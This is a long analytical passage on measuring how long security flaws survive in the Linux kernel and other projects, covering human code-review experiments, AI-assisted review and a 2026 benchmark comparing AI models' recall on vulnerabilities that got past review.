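An invented example illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose developers introduce 100 flaws every December and always find them at the same pace: 40 within a year, 20 over the next two years, and the other 40 spread evenly over the ten years after that. The true mean lifetime is 3.8 years. If the record starts in 2005 and a researcher examines it 20 years later, the flaws fixed in the final year have the correct mean lifetime of 3.8 years, but those fixed over all 20 years have a mean of about 2.9.

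So Qu's lower figure isn't necessarily the better one. The real kernel is less regular than the example, though. It has grown, which adds young flaws to any recent year's fixes. The mean for any one year also depends partly on where people looked, and in 2025 they seem to have worked through a lot of old networking code. Networking flaws fixed that year had a mean lifetime of 5.2 years, compared with 2.9 over the full history, while for graphics drivers both figures were 1.4.

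### Why recent flaws look short-lived

Grouped by the year in which they began, Qu's flaws seem to show enormous progress.

| Year introduced | Mean lifetime | Flaws in the data | Found within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 9.9 years | 1,033 | 0% |
| 2014 | 3.9 years | 3,991 | 31% |
| 2018 | 1.7 years | 11,334 | 54% |
| 2022 | 0.8 years | 11,090 | 69% |

Qu warns that the mean lifetimes are misleading. A flaw introduced in 2022 could have lasted at most four years by January 2026. Any from that year that will last ten have not been found yet, so the mean leaves them out. She considers the last column a fairer comparison.

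That column has the same problem, because its percentages are shares of only the flaws found so far. In the invented example, developers have found all 100 flaws from December 2010 by the start of 2026, 40 of them within a year, so the share is 40%. They have found only 60 of the flaws from December 2022, again 40 within a year, so the share is 67%. The mean lifetime also drops from 3.8 years to 1.0, even though developers found flaws equally fast in both cases.

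The 0% for 2010 instead reflects missing data. Kernel developers almost certainly found some of that year's mistakes within twelve months, but according to Shape of Code's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel*, they only began recording which change introduced a mistake in 2013. A flaw introduced in 2010 and fixed in 2011 would normally have no such tag, and so would be missing from Qu's data. The 2010 flaws in the data are the ones that lasted longer, which also explains their mean lifetime of 9.9 years.

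The table therefore lacks short-lived flaws at the top and long-lived ones at the bottom. Some of the improvement may still be real. Qu points to syzkaller, a kernel fuzzer released in 2015, and to new sanitizers. The rise from 54% to 69% between 2018 and 2022 has little to do with the missing tags, but long-lived flaws from 2018 had four more years to be found than those from 2022. Following both groups for the same length of time, say three years, would make the comparison fairer.

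### Longer lifetimes for vulnerabilities

Alexopoulos and colleagues studied vulnerabilities in 11 projects and found much longer lifetimes for the kernel than Qu did, with a mean of 4.7 years and a median of 3.7. One reason is that they counted only flaws with CVE numbers, and a flaw that developers fix before release rarely gets one. Vulnerabilities may also take longer to find because many cause no trouble until someone attacks the program.

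The two studies also report opposite trends, but they group flaws by different dates. Alexopoulos and colleagues grouped them by the year of the fix and found that, among kernel flaws with hand-checked dates, the mean lifetime rose by 155 days a year between 2011 and 2020. Qu grouped them by the year of introduction and found a steep fall. Grouping by fix year tends to produce a rise because the record was still too short for very old flaws to appear among the early fixes. Grouping by introduction year tends to produce a fall because recently introduced flaws can't yet have lasted long.

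Alexopoulos and colleagues also tested whether fuzzing had shortened flaw lifetimes. Modern fuzzers came into wide use around 2016 and are best at finding memory errors. The researchers expected the lifetimes of memory flaws to jump at first, as fuzzers found old ones, and then to fall well below those of other flaws. In the kernel, the lifetimes of both groups followed much the same trend throughout.

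This doesn't mean that fuzzing failed. By the time of the study, developers had fixed over 3,000 kernel bugs that syzkaller found, but most of these never got a CVE number, some because the fix came before the next release, so the data left out the fuzzer's quickest successes. The initial jump may also have lasted for years, because people kept extending fuzzing to new parts of the kernel. Researchers reported one batch of flaws in the kernel's USB code in 2017 and another in 2019, and a new fuzzing method then found more.

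*The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2023) reports a median lifetime of only 34 days, but that is the time from the first public sign of a vulnerability to the last change that mentions it in a given project. It excludes the years in which nobody knew about the flaw, so OpenBSD's 27-year-old flaw could have a lifetime of a few days.

| Study | Flaws counted | Start of lifetime | End of lifetime | Result |
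|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu | Kernel bugs with a "Fixes:" tag | Introducing change | Fix | Mean 2.1 years, median 0.7 |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Kernel vulnerabilities with a CVE number | Introducing change, sometimes estimated | Last fix | Mean 4.7 years, median 3.7 |
| Przymus and colleagues | CVEs in about 9,800 projects | First public sign | Last change that mentions the CVE | Median 34 days |

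Przymus and colleagues used survival analysis, a set of statistical methods that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The methods can account for these unfinished lifetimes, but only for patients the researchers know about, and nobody has a list of the kernel's undiscovered flaws. Survival analysis therefore works for measuring how fast projects fix known vulnerabilities, but it can't by itself correct Qu's figures for the flaws that are still hidden.

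### Differences between types of flaw

Qu sorted flaws into types by searching for keywords in the descriptions of the fixes. The table gives six of the eight types she lists.

| Type of flaw | What goes wrong | Mean lifetime | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race condition | The result depends on the exact timing of two operations | 5.1 years | 2.6 years |
| Integer overflow | A number gets too large for the space that holds it | 3.9 years | 2.2 years |
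| Use-after-free | The program uses memory it has already given up | 3.2 years | 1.4 years |
| Buffer overflow | The program writes past the end of a block of memory | 3.1 years | 1.5 years |
| Null dereference | The program follows an address that leads nowhere | 2.2 years | 0.7 years |
| Deadlock | Operations wait for each other for ever | 2.2 years | 0.8 years |

Race conditions last longest, probably because a test can run the faulty code a million times without hitting the bad timing. Deadlocks are found sooner because they freeze something and a user complains.

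All eight types last longer on average than the overall mean of 2.1 years, but together they make up only about 13% of the flaws. The rest must therefore average less than 2.1 years, and many are probably trivial. A follow-up, *Who Writes the Bugs?* (Qu, 2026), found that developers quickly fixed bugs whose descriptions mention typos, compiler warnings or build problems. The overall mean thus depends a good deal on how many trivial bugs the data include.

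Alexopoulos and colleagues found no reliable difference between types of vulnerability within the kernel. Their mean for timing flaws was 5.2 years, almost the same as Qu's, but their mean for memory flaws was 4.8 years. Qu's data include many memory bugs that people find early because they crash the system in ordinary use. Perhaps the memory bugs that survive long enough to get a CVE number are about as hard to find as other vulnerabilities. Alexopoulos and colleagues also had far fewer kernel flaws than Qu and had to estimate some of the dates, so they could have missed a modest difference.

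How long a flaw lasts also seems to depend on where in the kernel it is. Flaws in the drivers for CAN, a network used in cars and industrial machines, lasted 4.2 years on average, compared with 1.4 years for graphics drivers. Qu thinks the CAN code gets less testing, while the graphics code has dedicated fuzzing.

### The 117 "super-reviewers"

Qu also reports that 117 people catch bugs almost twice as fast as everyone else. The flaws they fixed had lasted 1.1 years on average, compared with 2.1 years for all flaws. The data can't establish that these people are better reviewers, but a difference that large would matter for any system of checking that depends on people.

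Qu defined a super-reviewer as someone who had fixed at least 100 bugs, with an average bug lifetime at least 20% below the overall mean. Because she selected people for short bug lifetimes, the group was bound to look fast. A developer who fixed 100 typical graphics bugs, which last 1.4 years on average, would qualify easily, but an equally observant developer working on CAN drivers, where the average is 4.2 years, almost certainly wouldn't. One of the fastest people on Qu's list was a lead developer of Intel's graphics driver.

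The figures also measure fixing rather than reviewing. Git records who wrote a fix, but that person may have learned of the bug from a user or a fuzzer. Qu acknowledges that reviewers who catch a bug before it enters the kernel don't appear in the data.

A similar doubt applies to her finding that bugs last 0.88 years when their author fixes them and 2.59 years when someone else does. Authors may well understand their code best, but an author who changes jobs after two years can't fix a bug found in the tenth, so other people fix most of the oldest bugs.

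### From 500 CVEs per release towards 2,000

In August 2026 Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, posted a graph of the CVEs fixed in each release. Releases 6.9 to 6.19 averaged about 500 fixed CVEs each. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* estimates from the graph that version 7.0 fixed roughly 1,200 and version 7.2 nearly 2,000. The Russian-language report *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026) puts the figure for 7.2 at more than 1,500.

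These are flaws that developers fixed, and many are older than the release that fixed them. In the discussion under the graph, Kroah-Hartman, who posts as gregkh, joked that it was as if "some random tools got a bit better in finding bugs". He added that release 5.15, from 2021, introduced the most CVEs.

Releases have also become larger, but not by enough to explain the rise in CVEs. Kroah-Hartman's slides, *Linux in the Land of LLMs*, give 78,209 changes for 2025 and a new release every eight or nine weeks, or about 13,000 changes per release. *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that version 7.3, from October 2026, set a record with 18,765 changes. That is an increase of less than 50%, while the number of CVEs at least tripled.

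The Linux kernel's developers assign CVE numbers very freely. They took over assigning them in 2024, as *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) notes. They explain in their CVE policy that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and that this is often unclear when the bug is fixed. They therefore assign numbers to "any bugfix that they identify" as a potential security issue. In July 2026 they published 432 CVEs in two days, according to SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026).

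curl's maintainers went the other way in 2026 and raised their bar, so a count of kernel CVEs and a count of curl's measure quite different things. Lifetimes from before and after 2024 may not be comparable either. If researchers repeated the 2022 study with today's kernel CVEs, they would include many more ordinary bugs, and the mean could fall even if nobody had become any better at finding flaws.

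But the policy was already in force when the count was around 500, so it doesn't explain the jump in 2026. AI searches probably explain much of it. For example, the Russian report mentions four CVEs in Intel's graphics driver whose entries credit AI-assisted analysis. That driver has dedicated fuzzing and some of the shortest lifetimes in Qu's data. The short average lifetime of its known flaws evidently didn't mean that few others were left.

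### The same flaw, reported twice in a week

Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, says the security list went from two or three reports a week to five to ten a day in the two years to early 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). He says most of the recent reports were correct. The list was also receiving duplicate reports of the same flaw every day, which had never happened before.

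Other maintainers agree. In an April email, Kroah-Hartman wrote that different groups were reporting the same issue within the few days it takes to merge a fix (Greg KH, 2026, in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "different people finding the same things with the same tools" (*Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc4*). The developers now ask reporters to treat any bug they find with AI as already public, because several researchers find such bugs at once, often on the same day (Linux kernel documentation, *Security bugs*).

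Part of the rise in duplicate reports comes from the number of reports, so it doesn't by itself show that AI tools all find the same flaws while human experts each find different ones. Fifty reports a week is about 20 times the old rate, which gives about 400 times as many pairs of reports that could match. If two human reports used to coincide once in eight years, the extra volume alone would make that happen about once a week. Duplicates now arrive daily, so Torvalds is probably right that the shared tools matter too.

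Because the tools are so similar, an estimate of the number of flaws based on these duplicates would probably be too low. The maintainers haven't published how many reports were duplicates, and the number of CVEs fixed per release was still rising months after they first complained.

### What a lifetime measures

A flaw's lifetime ends when somebody fixes it, whether a reviewer spotted it, a fuzzer triggered a crash, or a user's machine froze. Lifetime therefore measures how quickly review, testing and use together expose a flaw and lead to a fix.

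Ordinary use seems to play a large part in exposing kernel mistakes. Shape of Code found that 42% of the fixes made after a kernel release came within 200 days, while the release was spreading to more machines, and 58% came later. After 200 days, the total number of fixes grew roughly with the cube root of time, so doubling it took about eight times as long. A curve like that keeps rising forever, so it gives no estimate of how many mistakes are left.

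Even the date a flaw was fixed can be misleading. In January 2024 a netfilter developer noticed that some code failed to check the lengths of certain fields. The developer couldn't make the code crash but added a check anyway. A year later, a security researcher found a way round the check, and the developers fixed the flaw properly. The flaw had lasted five years by then, although someone had recognised the problem after four.

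Most importantly, lifetime leaves out the flaws that code review catches. Kernel developers discuss proposed changes on a mailing list that gets about 1,400 messages a day, and only the accepted version goes into git. If a reviewer catches a flaw during that discussion, it never reaches git, so it has no introducing change from which to measure a lifetime.

Suppose the developers of two projects each write 100 flaws. In the first project, reviewers catch 90 before merging, and the 10 they miss are obscure and last five years on average. In the second, reviewers catch only 10, and users run into the other 90 after an average of six months. The first project's reviewers catch nine times as many flaws, but the flaws they miss last ten times as long. If the second project hired better reviewers, the average lifetime of its missed flaws would probably go up, because the new reviewers would mostly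 catch the flaws that users had been finding quickly.

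## Studies that counted both what reviewers caught and what they missed

Data on old flaws and flaw lifetimes don't include the flaws reviewers caught before release. Researchers can count both catches and misses by asking people to review a program whose flaws the researchers already know. Several teams have done this and measured recall, the share of flaws found, but only for small programs with a few flaws each. Others have searched the archives of large projects for reviews that caught a security flaw and reviews that missed one.

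### Thirty developers, seven vulnerabilities

In 2013 Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to search a small web application for security flaws. *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2023) identifies the application as Anchor CMS. It had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, including SQL injection, in which text an attacker types into a form becomes part of a database command.

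None of the 30 developers found all seven flaws, but this rules out only very high detection rates. If each developer had an 80% chance of finding each flaw, independently of the others, about six of the 30 would find all seven (30 × 0.8^7). At 60%, the expected number who find all seven is below one. The result therefore fits developers who find most of the flaws as well as developers who find hardly any. Charoenwet and colleagues, looking back at this and similar studies, describe reviewers' effectiveness at finding security issues as relatively low.

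More experienced developers weren't reliably more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the variation in how many they caught may come from how willing they were to report doubtful cases rather than how much they noticed.

### The same code before and after a warning

A reviewer can miss a flaw because they don't recognise it or because they aren't looking for that kind of flaw. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues tried to separate these two causes. Without mentioning security, they asked 146 volunteers to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. Of the volunteers, 105 had at least three years of professional experience.

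The researchers randomly gave each participant one of two versions of the code. One was open to SQL injection. The other let employees buy extra days off but didn't stop them from buying a negative number, which would make the company pay them. Both flaws come from failing to check input. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug, which the researchers included to see whether participants were taking the task seriously.

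After the review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and let people look again.

| Flaw | Reviewers | Found before the warning | Found in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 65 (81%) |
| Negative number of days | 66 | 14 (21%) | 21 (32%) |
| Ordinary bug | 146 | 76 (52%) | 76 (52%) |

Braz and colleagues write that developers were seven times more likely to find the SQL injection than the other flaw. That figure is a ratio of odds, since 52 developers found the SQL injection and 28 missed it, while 14 found the other flaw and 52 missed it. The share who found the SQL injection was about three times as high, which is still a large difference for two flaws with the same cause. SQL injection is well known, and many developers recognise it on sight. To find the other flaw, a reviewer had to imagine someone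 asking for minus five days off. Many of the old flaws that AI systems found are more like the second one. To find Firefox's table flaw, for instance, a reader had to ask what happens when a table has tens of thousands of rows.

The warning helped mainly with the familiar flaw. Of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection, 13 found it on the second look, and people most often explained that they had needed a reminder to think about security. Inattention therefore seems to explain a good part of those misses. Of the 52 who had missed the negative number, only seven found it, even though they now knew something was there. Eight said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

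The experiment had no group that looked again without a warning, so extra time could explain some of the gain. But none of the 70 people who missed the ordinary bug the first time found it on the second look, though some may have skipped that look because it was optional. Even so, looking again seems to have helped only with the kind of flaw the warning mentioned.

### Instructions and checklists

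Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 people to review 160 lines of code that registered new users on a website, and gave different groups different instructions from the start. The code had two vulnerabilities. When a database error occurred, it copied users' private details into a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can now break quickly.

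One group received no special instructions. The researchers told the other three to look for security problems and also gave two of them a checklist. The longer checklist had 22 questions. The shorter one had seven, all relevant to the code.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw | Recall for both flaws together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) | 12% |
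| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) | 54% |
| The same, with a 22-question checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) | 51% |
| The same, with a 7-question checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) | 57% |

A simple instruction raised recall from 12% to 54%. The paper's "eight times" is again a ratio of odds. Participants were randomly assigned their instructions, so the gap is unlikely to come from differences in ability. The 3% figure rests on one person out of 33, and the true rate could easily be 10%. That person worked at a bank that had emailed its staff warnings about sensitive information in logs, so the employer had more or less supplied the missing instruction.

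The same thing happens when people write code. Braz and colleagues cite an experiment by Naiakshina and colleagues in which 40 students had to store passwords. None of the 20 whose instructions didn't mention security stored them securely, while 12 of the 20 who were told to produce a secure solution took at least some precautions.

The experiment detected no benefit from the checklists, even though both included questions about the two flaws. Asking whether an encryption method is strong doesn't help someone who believes that MD5 is strong, and one participant with a checklist had judged it a good choice. A few others ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review. With about 40 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of ten percentage points.

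The study also leaves open whether the instruction had drawbacks. The researchers recorded whether each person found the two vulnerabilities, which doesn't show how many false alarms people raised or how many ordinary bugs they overlooked while thinking about security.

These rates help explain why old flaws survive. Suppose ten people read some code for reasons other than security, and each has a 3% chance of noticing a flaw like the one in the log. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.97^10, or 74%. If three people of the same ability look for security problems, and each has a 46% chance of noticing the flaw, the chance that all three miss it is 16%. Knowing how many people have read a file is therefore of little use without knowing what they were looking for. Reviewers who lack the same piece of knowledge, as many did with MD5, would miss more than these calculations imply.

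### Caught and missed flaws in Chromium OS

Volunteers reviewing 160 lines for an experiment may behave differently from maintainers reviewing their own project. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, by Paul, Turzo and Bosu, examines real Chromium OS reviews from between 2011 and 2019.

The researchers searched review comments for 105 words such as "overflow", "race" and "exploit", then narrowed the 7,572 matching comments by hand to 516 reviews in which someone had caught a security defect. To identify defects that reviewers had missed, they took 239 security defects that developers had fixed later and applied a version of SZZ, an algorithm that traces a fix back to the changes that introduced the defect. After checking the results by hand, they had 374 changes that had introduced a defect and passed review.

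The kinds of defect in the two groups were very different.

| Type of defect | Caught | Missed | Share caught in this sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 | 100% |
| Failing to release memory or another resource | 71 | 4 | 95% |
| Race condition | 73 | 10 | 88% |
| Wrong calculation, such as the size of a buffer | 65 | 17 | 79% |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 | 12% |
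| Faulty input checking | 9 | 72 | 11% |
| Using a resource after releasing it | 3 | 62 | 5% |

Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tend to catch defects they can recognise from a few lines and miss those that depend on wider context or on running the code. A call to a dangerous function is visible on one line, but a reviewer may have to follow memory through several files to see that the code uses it after releasing it. The 20-year-old XSLT flaw in Firefox and the serious HTTP/2 flaw in curl were both of this kind.

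Reviewers caught 73 of 83 race conditions here, which is surprising because race conditions had the longest average lifetime of the kernel flaws that Qu studied. The projects differ, but the two results are compatible. A race condition can be fairly easy to spot for a reviewer who knows to look for one but very hard for a test to trigger, so the few that get past review could last for years. Yu and colleagues, whose work *SeRe* summarises, also found that reviewers often flagged race conditions and resource leaks but often missed SQL injection. The SQL injection result is worse for reviewers than the 65% in the 2021 experiment.

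The search method may exaggerate some of these differences. The keywords included the names of several dangerous functions, so catches of that type were easy to find. They also included "dangling", the usual term for a reference to memory that the program has released, but the search could miss a catch if the reviewer wrote "we've already freed this" instead. When reviewers fail to notice a dangerous function, the bug tracker may record the resulting memory error instead, which would help explain why the row for dangerous functions has no misses. Still, 3 out of 65 would remain a poor score unless the search overlooked a great many catches.

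### Why 516 out of 890 is not a recall

Reviewers caught 516 of the 890 security defects in the two Chromium OS groups combined, or 58%, but this is not a reliable estimate of the share they catch overall. The researchers collected catches and misses in different ways, and nobody knows what share of either they found. The keyword search would have missed catches that reviewers described in other words. The bug tracker lists only defects that somebody later discovered, and one defect could trace back to several changes.

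The next table shows what the true recall would be under three assumptions about how complete the two collections are.

| Share of all catches in the sample | Share of all misses in the sample | True recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 58% |
| 50% | 25% | 41% |
| 25% | 80% | 82% |

Case-control studies in medicine have the same limitation. Researchers choose how many people with and without a disease to recruit, so those numbers can't show how common the disease is. The studies can still show which features are associated with it.

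An invented example shows why. Suppose reviewers catch 80 of 100 defects in changes that fix bugs, and 50 of 100 in other changes. The odds of a catch are 4 to 1 for the bug fixes and 1 to 1 for the rest, so the odds ratio is 4. Now suppose the sample includes only half of the catches and a fifth of the misses. It then contains 40 catches and 4 misses for the bug fixes, and 25 catches and 10 misses for the other changes. Recall appears to be 91% and 71% instead of 80% and 50%, but the odds are now 10 and 2.5, and their ratio is still 4. This works as long as the sample includes the same share of catches from both kinds of change, and the same share of misses from both.

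In the real data, reviewers' odds of catching a flaw were 4.55 times as high when the change was a bug fix. Perhaps reviewers are more careful with code that has already gone wrong. The best predictor of a miss was the number of directories a change touched, which fits the idea that reviewers struggle when the relevant code is spread out.

Reviewers were more likely to catch defects in files they had often reviewed before, but those who had done more reviews overall were more likely to miss a defect. Paul and colleagues suggest this could be due to fatigue, haste, or a lack of security skills that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach. Busy reviewers may also get harder changes. The number of reviewers made no clear difference, and Thompson and Wagner found much the same across thousands of projects.

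Longer reviews caught more defects, and the researchers recommend against rushing. However, catching a defect also makes a review longer, because the author has to correct the code and resubmit it. This could explain some of the link between review time and defects caught.

### When a reviewer notices and the flaw goes in anyway

The studies so far treat a flaw as either caught or missed, but Charoenwet and colleagues found that real reviews are less clear-cut. They started with 135,560 review comments from OpenSSL and PHP, a widely used programming language for websites. A program ranked the comments by how closely they resembled descriptions of coding weaknesses, which are mistakes that can lead to a vulnerability. The researchers then read 6,146 of the comments.

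In a preliminary sample of 400 comments from each project, reviewers mentioned such weaknesses 21 to 33.5 times as often as explicit vulnerabilities. The very low share of security comments in other projects may therefore understate how much reviewers contribute to security. A reviewer who asks for a missing check may prevent an attack without mentioning security, just as OpenBSD's auditors could by fixing ordinary errors.

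Reviewers' concerns didn't closely match the projects' known vulnerabilities. Memory errors and poor resource management made up only 4% to 9% of the concerns but 17% to 29% of the vulnerabilities. Reviewers may be weak at spotting these mistakes, but a list of known vulnerabilities leaves out whatever they caught, so it overrepresents the types they are worst at catching. The list also depends on how people search released code, and fuzzers and sanitizers are particularly good at exposing memory errors.

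When a reviewer raised a concern, developers tried to fix the problem about 40% of the time. In roughly another third of cases, they acknowledged it but didn't change the code under review. Sometimes they promised to deal with it later, and sometimes people couldn't agree on a solution. Developers dismissed 14% to 26% of the concerns after discussion cleared them up. In 6% to 9% of cases, the project merged the code with the discussion unresolved.

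Some of those unresolved concerns may have been mistaken. If they were all real, judging reviewers by the flaws that survive would slightly underestimate how many they notice, because some flaws survive even after a reviewer points them out. Suppose reviewers point out 50 of 100 flaws, and 8% of those 50 get merged anyway. Then 54 flaws survive, including four that a reviewer noticed. Recall is 50% when measured from the reviewers' comments but 46% when measured from the merged code alone.

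### Reviewers who start from an AI's comments

Many reviewers now see an AI system's comments before writing their own, and *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects what they find. Its 29 participants, nearly all working developers with a median of ten years' programming experience, completed 72 reviews of programs between 75 and 528 lines long. The researchers had planted 48 problems across the programs. Most, such as duplicated code or a comment that didn't match the program, made the code harder to maintain. The rest made the program do the wrong thing.

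In a third of the reviews, people worked without help. In another third, they began with a review by GPT-4, a model from OpenAI. In the rest, they began with a list of every planted problem, which the researchers had written but presented as the work of an AI.

Some reviewers worked alone, and others started from GPT-4's review. Each group found a median of 50% of the planted problems, although GPT-4's review already contained 42% of them on average. Those who started from GPT-4's review reported more problems overall, 11.8 per review compared with 7.7, but the extra ones were mostly minor.

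The combination found far fewer problems than it would have if people had found their usual half of what GPT-4 missed. GPT-4 had already listed 42% of the problems, so finding half of the remaining 58% would have brought the total to 71%. GPT-4's list may have discouraged people from searching elsewhere, or GPT-4 may have mostly found problems that people would have found anyway. The recall figures are consistent with both explanations.

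Where reviewers commented suggests that the list narrowed their attention. Those working alone commented on 484 different lines in total, while those who started from GPT-4's reviews covered only 371, despite reporting more problems. Two people reviewing the same program were also more likely to pick out the same lines if both had started from the AI's review. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the AI's comments only after they have finished their own. That would also make the two reviews more independent.

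People who started from the complete list usually kept everything on it, so their recall was close to 100%. They took about as long as people working alone and were no more confident in the result, perhaps because they still had to check each item against the code.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would probably list more of the problems. This would raise the recall of the final review but wouldn't necessarily make people search the rest of the code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026) still cites results like these as a reason not to trust AI reviews too much. Evidence from daily work is less worrying. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that the average number of human comments fell only from 0.31 to 0.28 after a company introduced an AI reviewer, a drop that could be due to chance. But nobody knew how many flaws the code contained,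 so the comments can't be used to tell whether people's recall changed.

### From a short experiment to a real project

The recall in these experiments could be higher or lower than in ordinary work, because their conditions differ from a maintainer's in several ways.

| In the experiments | In a large project | Likely effect on the experiments' recall |
|---|---|---|
| Every program contains a flaw | Most changes contain no serious flaw | Raises it |
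| A few hundred lines contain everything relevant | The cause may lie in several distant files | Raises it |
| Everyone counted has read the code | Some code gets little or no review | Raises it |
| Reviewers have never seen the program | Maintainers may know it well | Lowers it |
| One person reads the code in one sitting | Many people may read it over the years | Lowers it |
| Mistakes have no consequences | Mistakes can harm users | Lowers it |

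The rarity of real flaws may greatly affect how well reviewers catch them. The Chromium OS researchers found one caught security defect for about every 785 reviews. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) found 413 vulnerable changes among 267,046 review requests in ten projects, or about one in 650. Even if the true number were ten times higher, a reviewer could check 60 or 70 changes without seeing a vulnerability. It is hard to stay alert for something so rare, whereas a volunteer in an experiment may well suspect that the researchers have planted a flaw.

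*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated changes in a large collection from GitHub received no review. Experiments measure recall only on code that people have read, so, as with Firefox, unread code lowers overall recall.

The experiments also lost many of their volunteers. Of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment, 357 didn't finish, and the researchers excluded another 15. Those who stayed were probably more patient than average, which would raise the share of flaws they caught.

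In the Chromium OS data, reviewers did better with files they had reviewed often, which suggests that familiarity with a program helps. An outsider with half an hour to review a strange program lacks that advantage. Time matters even more for old flaws. OpenBSD's auditors could return to the same file over many years, so together they could catch a far larger share of its flaws than one person could in a single sitting.

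Researchers who plant flaws know where they are, but they also decide how hard the flaws are to find. Both teams led by Braz ran trials beforehand to see how many people found their flaws, because they wanted ones that were neither trivial nor nearly impossible to find. Tufano and colleagues avoided bugs that people would notice immediately, such as those that make a program crash. Moderate recall in these studies is therefore partly a result of their design. Researchers don't set the difficulty of natural flaws, but they can use only those that somebody has already found.

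The effect of the security instruction is a more reliable result than any one group's recall, because all four groups reviewed code with the same two flaws. But the effect may not hold for much harder flaws. If the researchers had used something like OpenBSD's 1998 flaw, perhaps nobody would have found it in one sitting, whatever their instructions.

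## Two benchmarks that compare AI reviewers with human reviewers

Experiments with volunteers show how often people catch flaws in a few hundred lines of unfamiliar code, while two benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems) from autumn 2026 use real changes to real projects. In one benchmark, the best AI reviewer found 78% of the flaws that human reviewers had let through. In the other, the best AI reviewer found less than 4% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised. Someone who saw only one of these results might conclude either that AI can replace human reviewers or that it can barely help them.

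### 265 vulnerabilities that got past review

SecPRBench, which Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, contains 265 changes to nine systems, including Firefox, OpenSSL, curl, FFmpeg and V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. All but seven introduced a vulnerability that nobody reported until after the project had merged the change. Those seven were attempted fixes that left an existing vulnerability in place. In one, a SQLite developer added a length check that used 30 bytes where the code needed 46.

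To confirm that each change had introduced its flaw, Yang and colleagues ran the same input on three versions of the program: one from just before the change, one with the change, and one with both the change and the later repair. A case passed if the failure appeared only in the second version. Automatic checks, mostly of this kind, settled 217 cases. People judged the other 48, some of which no such test could settle. In one Firefox case, the flaw was a timing error that AddressSanitizer didn't detect even when the faulty code ran.

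Each AI reviewer got the change, its description and the rest of the program's code, but not the project's history or the internet. It was asked for a security review but wasn't told whether the change contained a flaw. The developers who approved these changes may not have had security in mind, and Braz and colleagues found that asking people for a security review can by itself greatly raise their recall.

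### What counts as finding the flaw

A report counted only if it explained what triggers the failure, which operation becomes unsafe and what condition the code violates, so naming the right line wasn't enough. One nine-line change to curl left a request using memory that belonged to a connection, and curl could free that memory too early. All eight models commented on the right file, but four described memory that curl never frees, which is a different error, and the three OpenAI models called the line a logic bug.

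This rule may be too strict for judging whether a review would have prevented the flaw. One model noted that the request pointed into the connection's memory, but concluded that this was a leak and a possible future hazard. A maintainer who read that might well have corrected the line anyway, as OpenBSD's auditors would have.

A much looser rule would be worse, though. The researchers also gave the models repaired versions of the changes, and in 75% of those scans the model still reported something in a file that had held the flaw. If naming the file were enough to count as finding the flaw, the models would score higher on the repaired code than the 63% they actually averaged on the flawed code.

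### What the models found and missed

| Model | Vulnerabilities found, out of 265 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 207 | 78.1% |
| GPT-6 sol | 202 | 76.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | 198 | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 148 | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 luna | 147 | 55.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 86 | 32.5% |
| At least one of the eight | 242 | 91.3% |

The differences among the top four could easily be due to chance. In 68% of misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described the wrong mechanism. In another 22%, it reported nothing. Finding the right file was easy because the change nearly always included it.

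The models struggled with some of the same things as human reviewers. Their recall averaged 73% for memory errors but 52% for logic errors. Recall was 70% when the cause lay in one file and 39% when it involved five or more. In Chromium OS, the number of directories a change touched was the best predictor of whether human reviewers would miss a flaw.

All eight models missed the same 23 of the 265 vulnerabilities. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all eight missing a given vulnerability would have been about 1 in 5,000, so they probably wouldn't all have missed even one. Some vulnerabilities may be much harder to find than others, or the models may share blind spots. The scoring may also have been too strict in some of these cases.

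Because researchers know the total here, SecPRBench can also show how far an overlap estimate goes wrong. GPT-6 sol found 202 flaws, GPT-5.6 sol found 148, and they had 144 in common:

202 × 148 ÷ 144 ≈ 208

The true total is 265, so the estimate leaves out more than a fifth of the flaws. Based on that estimate, GPT-6 sol's recall would be 97% instead of 76%. The two models are related and come from one company, so they are a poor pair for the method.

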